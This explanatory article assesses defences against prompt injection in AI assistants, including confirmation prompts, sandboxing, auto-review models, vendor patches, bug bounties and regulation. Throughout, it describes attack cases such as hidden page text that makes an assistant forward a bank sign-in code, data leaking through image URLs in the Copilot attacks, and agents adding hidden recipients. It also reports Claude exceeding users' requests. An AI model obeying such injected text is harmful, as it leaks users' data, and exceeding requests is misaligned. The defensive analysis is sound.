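The assistant could also ask for approval before it saves anything from outside material. The application, rather than the model, would display the exact entry and its source in a box outside the chat. It would ask Marta about the accountant's address on the day she opened the malicious page, while she could still remember which page it was. However, she might well approve a note saying that she trusts a certain trade magazine.

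Microsoft's list of protections for its own assistants does not mention expiry or separate approval, and a search found no published test of either.

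## Confirmation prompts, and whether they return the problem to the user

Many design-level defences end by asking the user a question. CaMeL asks Marta to approve any email to an address that is not on her list. ChatGPT may ask her before it opens a web address that OpenAI's crawler has never recorded. Under Meta's Rule of Two, an assistant with all three risky properties can still act if a person supervises it.

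The case for these confirmations is that ordinary software enforces them, so the email isn't sent until somebody clicks, even if a malicious page has completely fooled the model. OpenAI holds that potentially dangerous actions should not happen silently, and a confirmation could give the victim of a theft like EchoLeak a chance to refuse it. Marta also knows better than any software what she wanted her assistant to do.

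But the software only requires a click. If Marta has to spot what is wrong before she presses "Allow", the prompt seems to rely on her judgment, much as user education does.

### What browser warnings showed

Browser makers had this argument years earlier about SSL warnings, which a browser shows when it can't verify a website's identity. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has made a setup mistake. The user can go back or continue.

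Early laboratory studies were discouraging. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes one from 2006 in which 15 of 22 people quickly clicked through Firefox's warning without reading it, although they knew they should be looking for signs of danger. In a 2009 study, 90% of people visiting their bank's site continued past the warning in Firefox 2, compared with 55% for the redesigned warning in Firefox 3. In another experiment, researchers sent people fake shopping emails. Among Internet Explorer users, the phishing sites fooled 90% of those who saw a passive warning and 45% of those who saw one that interrupted them. The sites fooled nobody who saw Firefox's interrupting warning.

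Akhawe and Felt then measured what people did on their own computers, using records of more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past only 9% to 23% of malware and phishing warnings, but past 33% of Firefox's SSL warnings and 70.2% of Chrome's.

Accuracy is one likely reason for the gap. The malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, while many SSL warnings were false alarms. Chrome also repeated its SSL warning on every visit, whereas Firefox remembered a user's decision. Akhawe and Felt found that people who saw warnings more often paid less attention to them, an effect called habituation.

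Extra clicks are a less convincing explanation. Firefox required three clicks to get past an SSL warning and Chrome only one, which could explain why Chrome's users continued more often. But Chrome's users also continued more often past malware and phishing warnings, where Chrome required two clicks and Firefox one.

So warnings can work, but those browsers interrupted people after detecting something suspicious. Most AI agents that ask for permission ask before every action of a certain type, and nearly all of those actions are harmless.

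### How often people say yes

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most of the commands are probably fine, so people have little reason to check them. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that people are careless. Suppose Marta's assistant asks her for permission 20 times a day, and an attacker reaches her once a year. She will see about 7,300 requests a year, one of them harmful. If she approves them all unread, she will be right more than 99.9% of the time. Reading each one for five seconds would take her about ten hours a year.

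Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to find out whether people would notice a harmful permission request. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

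The testers were not risking their own files, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that asks fewer questions. Still, neither point explains why testers did so much worse later in a session.

Many users avoid confirmation prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. Users had approved actions automatically in 80 cases, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine whatever the script contains.

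Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to be enough. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. This may be because they used agents more, but the result doesn't support the idea that awareness makes people read prompts.

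### Whether people notice a hijacked assistant

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks to do with an AI agent, such as choosing between job applicants or answering email. Each person did three tasks, and an attack had compromised the agent in all of them. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual.

People noticed something in 8.6% of cases when they saw only a general notice at the start. A reminder beside each answer raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output looked suspicious raised it to 25%. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so these comparisons are rough.

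The alert helped most where people could easily check the answer. In the web search task, it raised the share of people who noticed the attack from 9.8% to 50%. In the email task, where the agent leaked personal information and then deleted the evidence, it raised the share only from 9.3% to 15%. Some people who missed the attack also trusted the agent more afterwards, because they took the alerts as a sign that the system was protecting them. Lain and colleagues found a similar reaction to phishing lessons.

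The wording of the request matters too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

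The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four designs.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
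| The same facts, with a sentence stating the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped. The benefit of the final sentence is less certain, because the difference between the last two designs could be due to chance. Even with the best design, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a test where half the requests were unsafe. Someone who meets one attack in thousands of requests would presumably do worse.

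The software behind the best design could also block actions without asking the user. In a separate test with one agent, this cut the share of unsafe actions that went through from 43.3% to 5.0%, while blocking a small share of harmless ones. The two tests used different measures, so their results aren't directly comparable. But if software has detected that an action breaks the user's own instruction, asking the user whether to do it anyway gives the attacker another chance.

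People without a technical background may approve actions more or less readily than the percentages for developers suggest. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The approval requests gave the data, recipient or amount in plain language.

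People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the ones they hadn't requested. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions the assistant asked them about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions, although they saw fewer approval requests.

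Participants might have wanted some of these actions. Of the 34 people who approved every action individually, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Late in the study, Yan also added people only to the group with rules, so the assignment was not fully random. But the result casts some doubt on the idea that people will read prompts if they see fewer of them.

Some evidence suggests that supervision helps. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary of *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people overseeing an agent were better at avoiding manipulative websites, but the work tired them and narrowed their attention.

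### What developers use instead of constant prompts

Developers have mostly responded by asking users for permission less often. One method is a sandbox, a closed environment where an agent can reach only certain files and network addresses but can act without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut the number of permission requests by 84% in the company's own use.

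Another method gives the remaining decisions to a second AI model. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this in Codex. In an illustration from the company's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would once have interrupted the user. The reviewing model approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and it stopped to ask the user only three times.

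Anthropic's equivalent, auto mode, became the default for several Claude Code plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team subscribers, so the change is also reaching people who never write code.

In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed. Having a person also review every command would therefore have raised the share stopped to only 89.6%.

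The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the web pages the agent has read or the agent's explanations. Text on a malicious page therefore can't influence it directly. An attack through a pre-filled prompt link might still succeed, because the link's text arrives as a message from the user.

This makes security depend on a model again, and a model can miss things or be misled. An earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had done more than the user wanted. Anthropic said auto mode was no substitute for careful human review where the stakes were high. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead OpenAI's reviewer, and they don't expect systems of this kind to offer firm guarantees.

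### What makes a confirmation useful

The studies suggest that confirmations need to be rare. The median time for a confirmation in Hossain and colleagues' best design was 33 seconds. At that rate, Marta's 20 requests a day would take her about 67 hours a year, and she would soon stop reading them. One a week would take half an hour a year. Yan's results show that rarity isn't enough, so each request also has to show the exact data and where it is going so that she can judge it.

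The details in a confirmation prompt must come from outside the model. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, describe a hijacked agent that asks to email a report to the user's boss without mentioning that it has added the attacker as a hidden recipient. If the application instead builds the request from the email it is about to send, both recipients appear. The approvers in their tests were only AI models and simulated people, but even a careful person can't object to a recipient who isn't shown in the request.

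The application also has to carry out exactly what the user approved. European payment rules already require something similar. The code that authorises an online payment works only for the amount and payee the customer saw.

Finally, the default should be refusal. If Marta closes the window or is asleep when the assistant asks, nothing should leave her mailbox. Codex's four safer alternatives suggest that a refusal often inconveniences the user only slightly. The application should also limit repeated requests, or a hijacked assistant could keep asking until she gave in.

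### Two dialogs for the same email

Marta has asked her assistant to summarise the page about fire-safety rules. The hidden paragraph has persuaded it to forward a message from her bank. One application might show her this:

> Your assistant needs to use Email to finish your task.
>
> Allow | Always allow | Not now

Another might show her this:

> Forward a message from your bank?
>
> To: intake@guesthouse-forms.example. You have never written to this address.
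>
> Message: "Your sign-in code is 482913", from Marlow Bank, received today at 14:02.
>
> You asked: "Summarise this page about fire-safety rules."
>
> **Don't send** | Send anyway

The vague dialog would look the same if the assistant were emailing the summary to Marta's business partner, so reading it carefully wouldn't help her. It also offers "Always allow", which would remove her chance to refuse the next attack. With the specific dialog, she doesn't need to know anything about prompt injection, only to see that summarizing fire-safety rules doesn't require sending anyone her bank code. Ordinary software can fill in every line of that dialog from the pending email, her sent messages and her original request.

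She could still press the wrong button. The warning about a new address would also soon become less effective, because she writes to new guests every day. A better rule would let the assistant reply to a guest without asking, unless the reply contained something from elsewhere in her mailbox. The application would have to track where each piece of text came from, as CaMeL does.

The specific dialog would help less against the false laundry invoice, where only the account number is wrong. The application could show that the number had changed since the last payment, but Marta would still have to phone the laundry to check it.

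Marta may not need a confirmation prompt for the bank's sign-in code. Hardly anyone has a good reason to forward such a code to a stranger, so the application could block the message and ask for confirmation only when she might reasonably say yes.

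## What counts as a real fix

When Microsoft patched Reprompt in January 2026, TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot AI attack took just a single click to compromise users* reported that the patch blocked prompt injection through web addresses. But until August, attackers could still use a different link to run their prompts in Copilot. Varonis had told Microsoft about this second attack, CoSnitch, a month before the Reprompt patch.

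"Engineers should fix this" can mean blocking each attack as it appears or making a whole kind of attack impossible. Software companies usually block individual attacks, but they often get credit for having made the whole kind impossible.

### Six tests

Each of these tests comes from a way in which some earlier defence failed.

1. The fix closes a class of attack, not one instance. David C warns against filters that look for known phrases, because there are infinitely many ways to reword an instruction.
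2. It holds against an adaptive attack. Spotlighting stopped 99% of a standard set of attacks and less than 5% of those devised to beat it.
3. It protects people who notice nothing. EchoLeak's victim would have seen a broken image at most.
4. Software enforces it outside the model. A rule written into the model's instructions is only more text for the model to weigh against the attacker's.
5. It survives new features. ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps lacked an early check on web addresses that its website already had.
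6. Its cost in usefulness is known. Otherwise customers may turn the protection off once they discover what it prevents them from doing.

The fourth test requires the protection to be outside the model because engineers can read a rule in ordinary software and work out what it allows, whereas they can only sample a model's behaviour. If somebody could prove that a model never obeyed instructions in a stranger's text, the protection could be inside the model.

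The table applies the tests to nine defences. Some of the entries are judgements on which specialists could reasonably differ.

| Defence | Closes a class? | Holds against adaptive attacks? | Protects people who notice nothing? | Works outside the model? | Survives new features? | Cost known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameterised queries | Yes, for text supplied as a value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if programmers use them in each new query | Yes, small |
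| Phishing-resistant sign-in | Yes, for fake sign-in pages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the service drops weaker ways to sign in | Partly; adoption is slow |
| A single Copilot patch | No | Only on the route it closes | Yes | Usually | No | Rarely published |
| Input filter | No | No | Yes | It is often a second model | Only where developers connect it | Partly, as false alarms |
| Hardened model | It makes the class rarer | Better than before, with no guarantee | Yes | No | Partly; resistance varies by task | Partly; OpenAI reports no loss |
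| CaMeL | Yes, for actions outside the user's request | By design, with little testing | Yes, unless it asks the user | Yes | Only if new tools have correct labels and policies | Yes, often large |
| Removing automatic submission | No; the user may still send the prompt | No | No | Yes | Only if it covers every app and link format | Yes, one keypress |
| Confirmation prompt | No | No; attackers can make a request look ordinary | No | Yes, up to the click | Only if new actions trigger it | Partly, in time and attention |
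| User training | No | No | No | Yes | Only if people learn about each feature | Partly, in time |

Parameterised queries come closest to passing every test, but they give no protection where a programmer forgets to use them. That helps explain why SQL injection remained common for years after a remedy existed.

Working outside the model doesn't by itself make a defence a real fix, since a narrow patch can do that too. The hardened model fails the test of working outside the model, but it can help against bad advice, which most of the other technical defences miss. The tests are more useful for judging protection against theft than against bad advice.

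### What the Copilot patches left open

Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch all began with Copilot treating text in a link's address as the user's own request. Reprompt's link needed only that text, while CoSnitch's also needed an undocumented setting, which Varonis identifies as "autorun=1". Microsoft seems to have stopped ordinary links from running prompts but left another way to turn that behaviour on.

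The attacks also used familiar weaknesses to get the data out. EchoLeak, Reprompt, SearchLeak, CoSnitch and one of the ReLeak attacks sent it out inside a web address. In three of these cases, Microsoft's own services relayed the data (Teams in EchoLeak, Bing in the other two). Several protections were also too narrow, such as the one that checked only the first request.

These were arguably separate bugs. Varonis explains that SearchLeak needed three weaknesses at once, so repairing any one would have broken the attack. Two of the three were types that web developers had known about for years. Copilot Personal and Microsoft 365 Copilot are also different products. Varonis reported CoSnitch before Microsoft patched Reprompt, so CoSnitch doesn't show that a completed repair had failed. A run of discoveries also partly reflects where researchers are looking. Aim Labs spent about three months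 working out how Microsoft 365 Copilot operated before it found EchoLeak, according to Fortune (2025).

Suppose Microsoft had adopted two rules after EchoLeak. Under the first, a prompt from a link gets no access to the user's data. Under the second, nothing in Copilot automatically opens a web address, whether for a page, an image or a preview, unless a public crawler has already recorded it. The first rule would have prevented the thefts in Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch. The second would probably have prevented them too, along with the ReLeak attack that used an image. The rules would not have stopped CoSnitch's malicious page from writing to memory, and might not have stopped ReLeak's other two routes.

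The bugs were separate, but the same two design choices made many of them dangerous. Copilot gave a stranger's text the user's authority and let that text determine where data went. In January, Varonis advised makers of assistants to treat text from links as untrusted from start to finish, and to keep safeguards running through repeated and follow-up requests. Following that advice would come closer to a fix than any of the individual patches.

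*There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) argues that blocking one prompt barely protects anyone, because another will appear, often the same day, and that calling the flaw "fixed" makes defenders complacent. This is right about patches that block a particular wording, but less fair to patches that close an attack route, as Microsoft did when it stripped images from outside content in Copilot's answers. A company could avoid some of the complacency by stating which route it closed and which ones remain open.

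### Is the model or the application at fault?

In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, Joseph Thacker, who earns money by finding software flaws, argues that prompt injection is usually just a way to deliver an attack. He estimates that in about 95% of cases, the real vulnerability is what the application lets the model do after the injection.

His example is an assistant that summarises email. A stranger's message tells it to include a sign-in code in the summary and send the summary to the stranger. In one version of the application, the code leaves through an image that the browser loads automatically. In another, the assistant emails the code, and in a third, it opens a web address containing the code. The planted instruction is nearly the same in all three versions, but each needs a different fix. The developer can restrict where images come from in the first, require approval for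 outgoing mail in the second, and limit which addresses the assistant may open in the third.

Thacker allows an exception for systems whose only purpose is to make a judgement. Suppose a company uses an AI model to read its security logs and raise an alarm when it finds an intrusion. An intruder writes text into the logs that makes the model ignore the attack. No permission setting can prevent the missed alarm, and having a person check every log would defeat the purpose of the system. In this case, Thacker accepts that the injection itself is the vulnerability.

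NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also publishes models, blames the application even more consistently. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* compares a manipulated model to a database under SQL injection. The database works as designed, and the fault lies in the application that passed it an untrusted command.

A programmer who allows SQL injection by not using parameterised queries has made a mistake, but language models offer no equivalent protection against prompt injection. David C therefore regards the model's lack of a boundary between instructions and data as the underlying problem.

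MITRE's *CWE-1427*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, falls between these positions. It describes a product that builds its prompts so that the model can't distinguish the developer's directions from the user's input. In one example, a program prompts a model to explain the difference between two catalogue entries, and an attacker adds a demand for a pirate poem to one of the entry numbers. The fix is to accept only "CWE-" followed by digits.

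That works perfectly because a valid entry number has a fixed form. Emails from Marta's guests can take any form, so no such check could separate a booking request from an attack. MITRE rates input cleaning as highly effective without drawing this distinction, but it notes that indirect injection may have a different root cause, such as a developer trusting a third-party source they should not have.

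EchoLeak needed both a model that followed the email's instructions and a page that loaded the image, so removing either would have stopped it. Which one we call the root cause depends partly on whom we want to ask for a fix. Thacker's choice is more useful for preventing data theft, because the application's developer can make a reliable change quickly. It is less useful if model makers treat it as a reason to stop improving their models, since a better model helps every application built on it.

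### What companies accept as a flaw

The name given to a security flaw affects who gets paid for reporting it. Many companies run bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, and usually pay only the first person to report each one. Thacker complains that some companies treat any two reports containing the words "prompt injection" as duplicates, even when the flaws need different repairs. He advises researchers to put the specific fault in the report's title, as in "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent".

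Microsoft rates injections by their consequences. Its severity guide classes an injection that steals another person's data as critical if the attack requires no action from the victim, or important, one level lower, if the victim has to click. Getting a model to reveal its developer's hidden instructions doesn't count as a vulnerability. The ratings are guidelines, and Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical even though it needed a click.

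Microsoft's payments are less consistent with that principle. In a contest for invited researchers in February and March 2026, it offered up to $8,000 for manipulating Microsoft 365 Copilot's model, up to $20,000 for getting a server to fetch an attacker's address, and up to $30,000 for injecting code. Each report earned only the highest award it qualified for. An attack chain like SearchLeak, which combined a planted prompt with a misused Bing server, could therefore have earned more as a server flaw than as a prompt injection.

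The contest's terms also warned that researchers would typically earn nothing for reporting injections that affect only the attacker, flaws in badly designed agents that customers had built, or patterns for which Microsoft was already looking for a broad fix. The last exclusion keeps Microsoft from paying repeatedly for one problem, but it gives researchers less reason to show that a known problem has spread to a new feature.

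Google appears to exclude prompt injection itself from its AI bug bounty but accepts reports of many of its results. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported in October 2025 that injections themselves were out of scope, while stealing data, changing a victim's account and persistently manipulating someone's assistant were in scope. At the DEF CON security conference in 2026, Kotheimer and Di Bartolo's *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)* explained that the programme covers data theft and harmful actions caused by indirect injection. Google's policy is close to Thacker's position.

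In the same month it launched the programme, Google declined to fix a Gemini flaw involving instructions written in invisible characters in emails and calendar invitations. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) reports that Google called this social engineering and left users to protect themselves. That is hard to defend, because social engineering normally means deceiving a person, and here the hidden text targets the assistant and the person can't see it.

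In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty program for safety problems, including some that don't meet its definition of a security vulnerability. The program accepts reports of attacks in which a stranger's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least half the time.

The 50% threshold makes reports easier to confirm, but it is a poor measure of danger. An email that succeeds one time in ten would compromise about 1,000 people if 10,000 assistants read it. As models improve, more of the remaining attacks will fall below the threshold, but an attacker who can send several emails may still succeed.

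Some vendors reject a vulnerability report in a way that leaves users responsible for preventing the attack. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes an attack on a coding assistant. The vendor did not consider the attack a security issue because it expected a feature called Workspace Trust to prevent it. Workspace Trust asks programmers whether they trust the people who wrote the files in a folder, so the protection depends on the programmer's answer.

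### Vulnerability numbers

A flaw that a company accepts may also receive a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue that security teams use to track repairs. The people who run the catalogue have been deciding how it should handle AI. In October 2025, the CVE Board (2025) discussed a working group's draft guide, which reported that most problems arise in applications rather than in models. According to the security company Zafran, the group concluded early on that an injection which merely gets past a filter generally shouldn't receive a number, while one that exposes personal data can.

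A vulnerability number is most useful when it leads to a specific repair. GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code, had a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to steal the contents of a private discussion. The record published by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists the affected versions, so a company running GitLab can see which update it needs. A record of the general problem, that a language model sometimes follows instructions from strangers, would not help the company find an update to install.

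But a list of fixed vulnerabilities is a poor guide to the remaining risk. PointGuard AI's *Three Copilot CVEs Land in One Patch Tuesday* reported three more CVEs for Copilot in one of Microsoft's monthly updates in 2026. A customer reading those records would see that three vulnerabilities were fixed, but not the design choices that made similar ones likely.

### Legal duties and official guidance

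European law will soon put more responsibility on manufacturers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers "products with digital elements", including software. From 11 December 2027, it requires manufacturers to make these products secure by default, limit the ways people can attack them, and sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Its definition of a vulnerability includes any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a threat can exploit, so a manufacturer would gain little from arguing that prompt injection is only a means of delivery.

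The Act ties its requirements to the manufacturer's assessment of the risks. This leaves room to argue that a small remaining risk is acceptable, even though the rule on known vulnerabilities, read literally, might seem to forbid any assistant that reads email from strangers. The Act doesn't mention prompt injection, so regulators and courts will have to decide how much risk is too much.

The Act also covers assistants that run as apps on a phone or computer, including the remote processing the app needs to work, but it generally doesn't cover a service that people use only through a website. One duty began earlier, on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must now report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, but not ones that researchers have only demonstrated, and they must send a first warning within 24 hours.

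Government guidance goes further in principle but has less force. In 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from other countries published *Secure by Design* guidance, which asks software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security instead of leaving customers to protect themselves. In March 2024 CISA and the FBI urged manufacturers to eliminate the whole class of SQL injection vulnerabilities by using parameterised queries. Prompt injection has no equivalent remedy yet, so nobody can give manufacturers the same instruction for it.

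David C's advice for the UK follows a European technical standard for AI security, ETSI TS 104 223. He wants the people responsible for an organisation's risks to understand that no product they buy will remove the risk of prompt injection. He tells buyers to beware of anyone who claims to "stop" it, and to prefer suppliers who can explain how they reduce it.

### When the remaining risk is too high

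David C thinks a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, made a similar argument about AI browsers. He told Fortune (2025) that until there were clearer limits on what these systems may do and whose instructions they follow, it was reasonable to doubt that the trade-off made sense for everyday users.

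The opposing view is that organisations already tolerate imperfect defences. Steve Wilson of the security company Exabeam, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, compares defending AI agents to defending an organisation's staff, much as OpenAI does. Banks likewise accept some card fraud, because a system that prevented all of it would also refuse many legitimate purchases.

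The fraud comparison works well for an assistant that issues refunds. Suppose it has 10,000 conversations a month, 1% of them with attackers, and each attacker has a 3% chance of getting an undeserved refund. If the software caps refunds at $50, the expected loss is

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 × $50 = $150 a month.

Even if every attacker succeeded, the shop would lose only $5,000. It can count the losses, pays for them itself, and can lower the cap if they grow.

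A low failure rate helps Marta, but her mailbox has none of the shop's advantages. She can't get a stolen email back, and she may never learn that it was stolen. Her loss has no obvious maximum. The company that decides how much access the assistant gets doesn't bear that loss, much like the British banks that left customers to pay for card fraud.

Changing the AI's job can sometimes make the risk tolerable. The company in Thacker's example could keep its older, rule-based alarms and allow the AI model only to add to them. An intruder who fooled the model would then gain nothing beyond what the old system already missed, though the company would still have to handle all the old system's false alarms. Marta could similarly give her assistant a separate mailbox that receives only booking requests. Strangers could still mislead it about bookings, but it couldn't reach her bank's messages.
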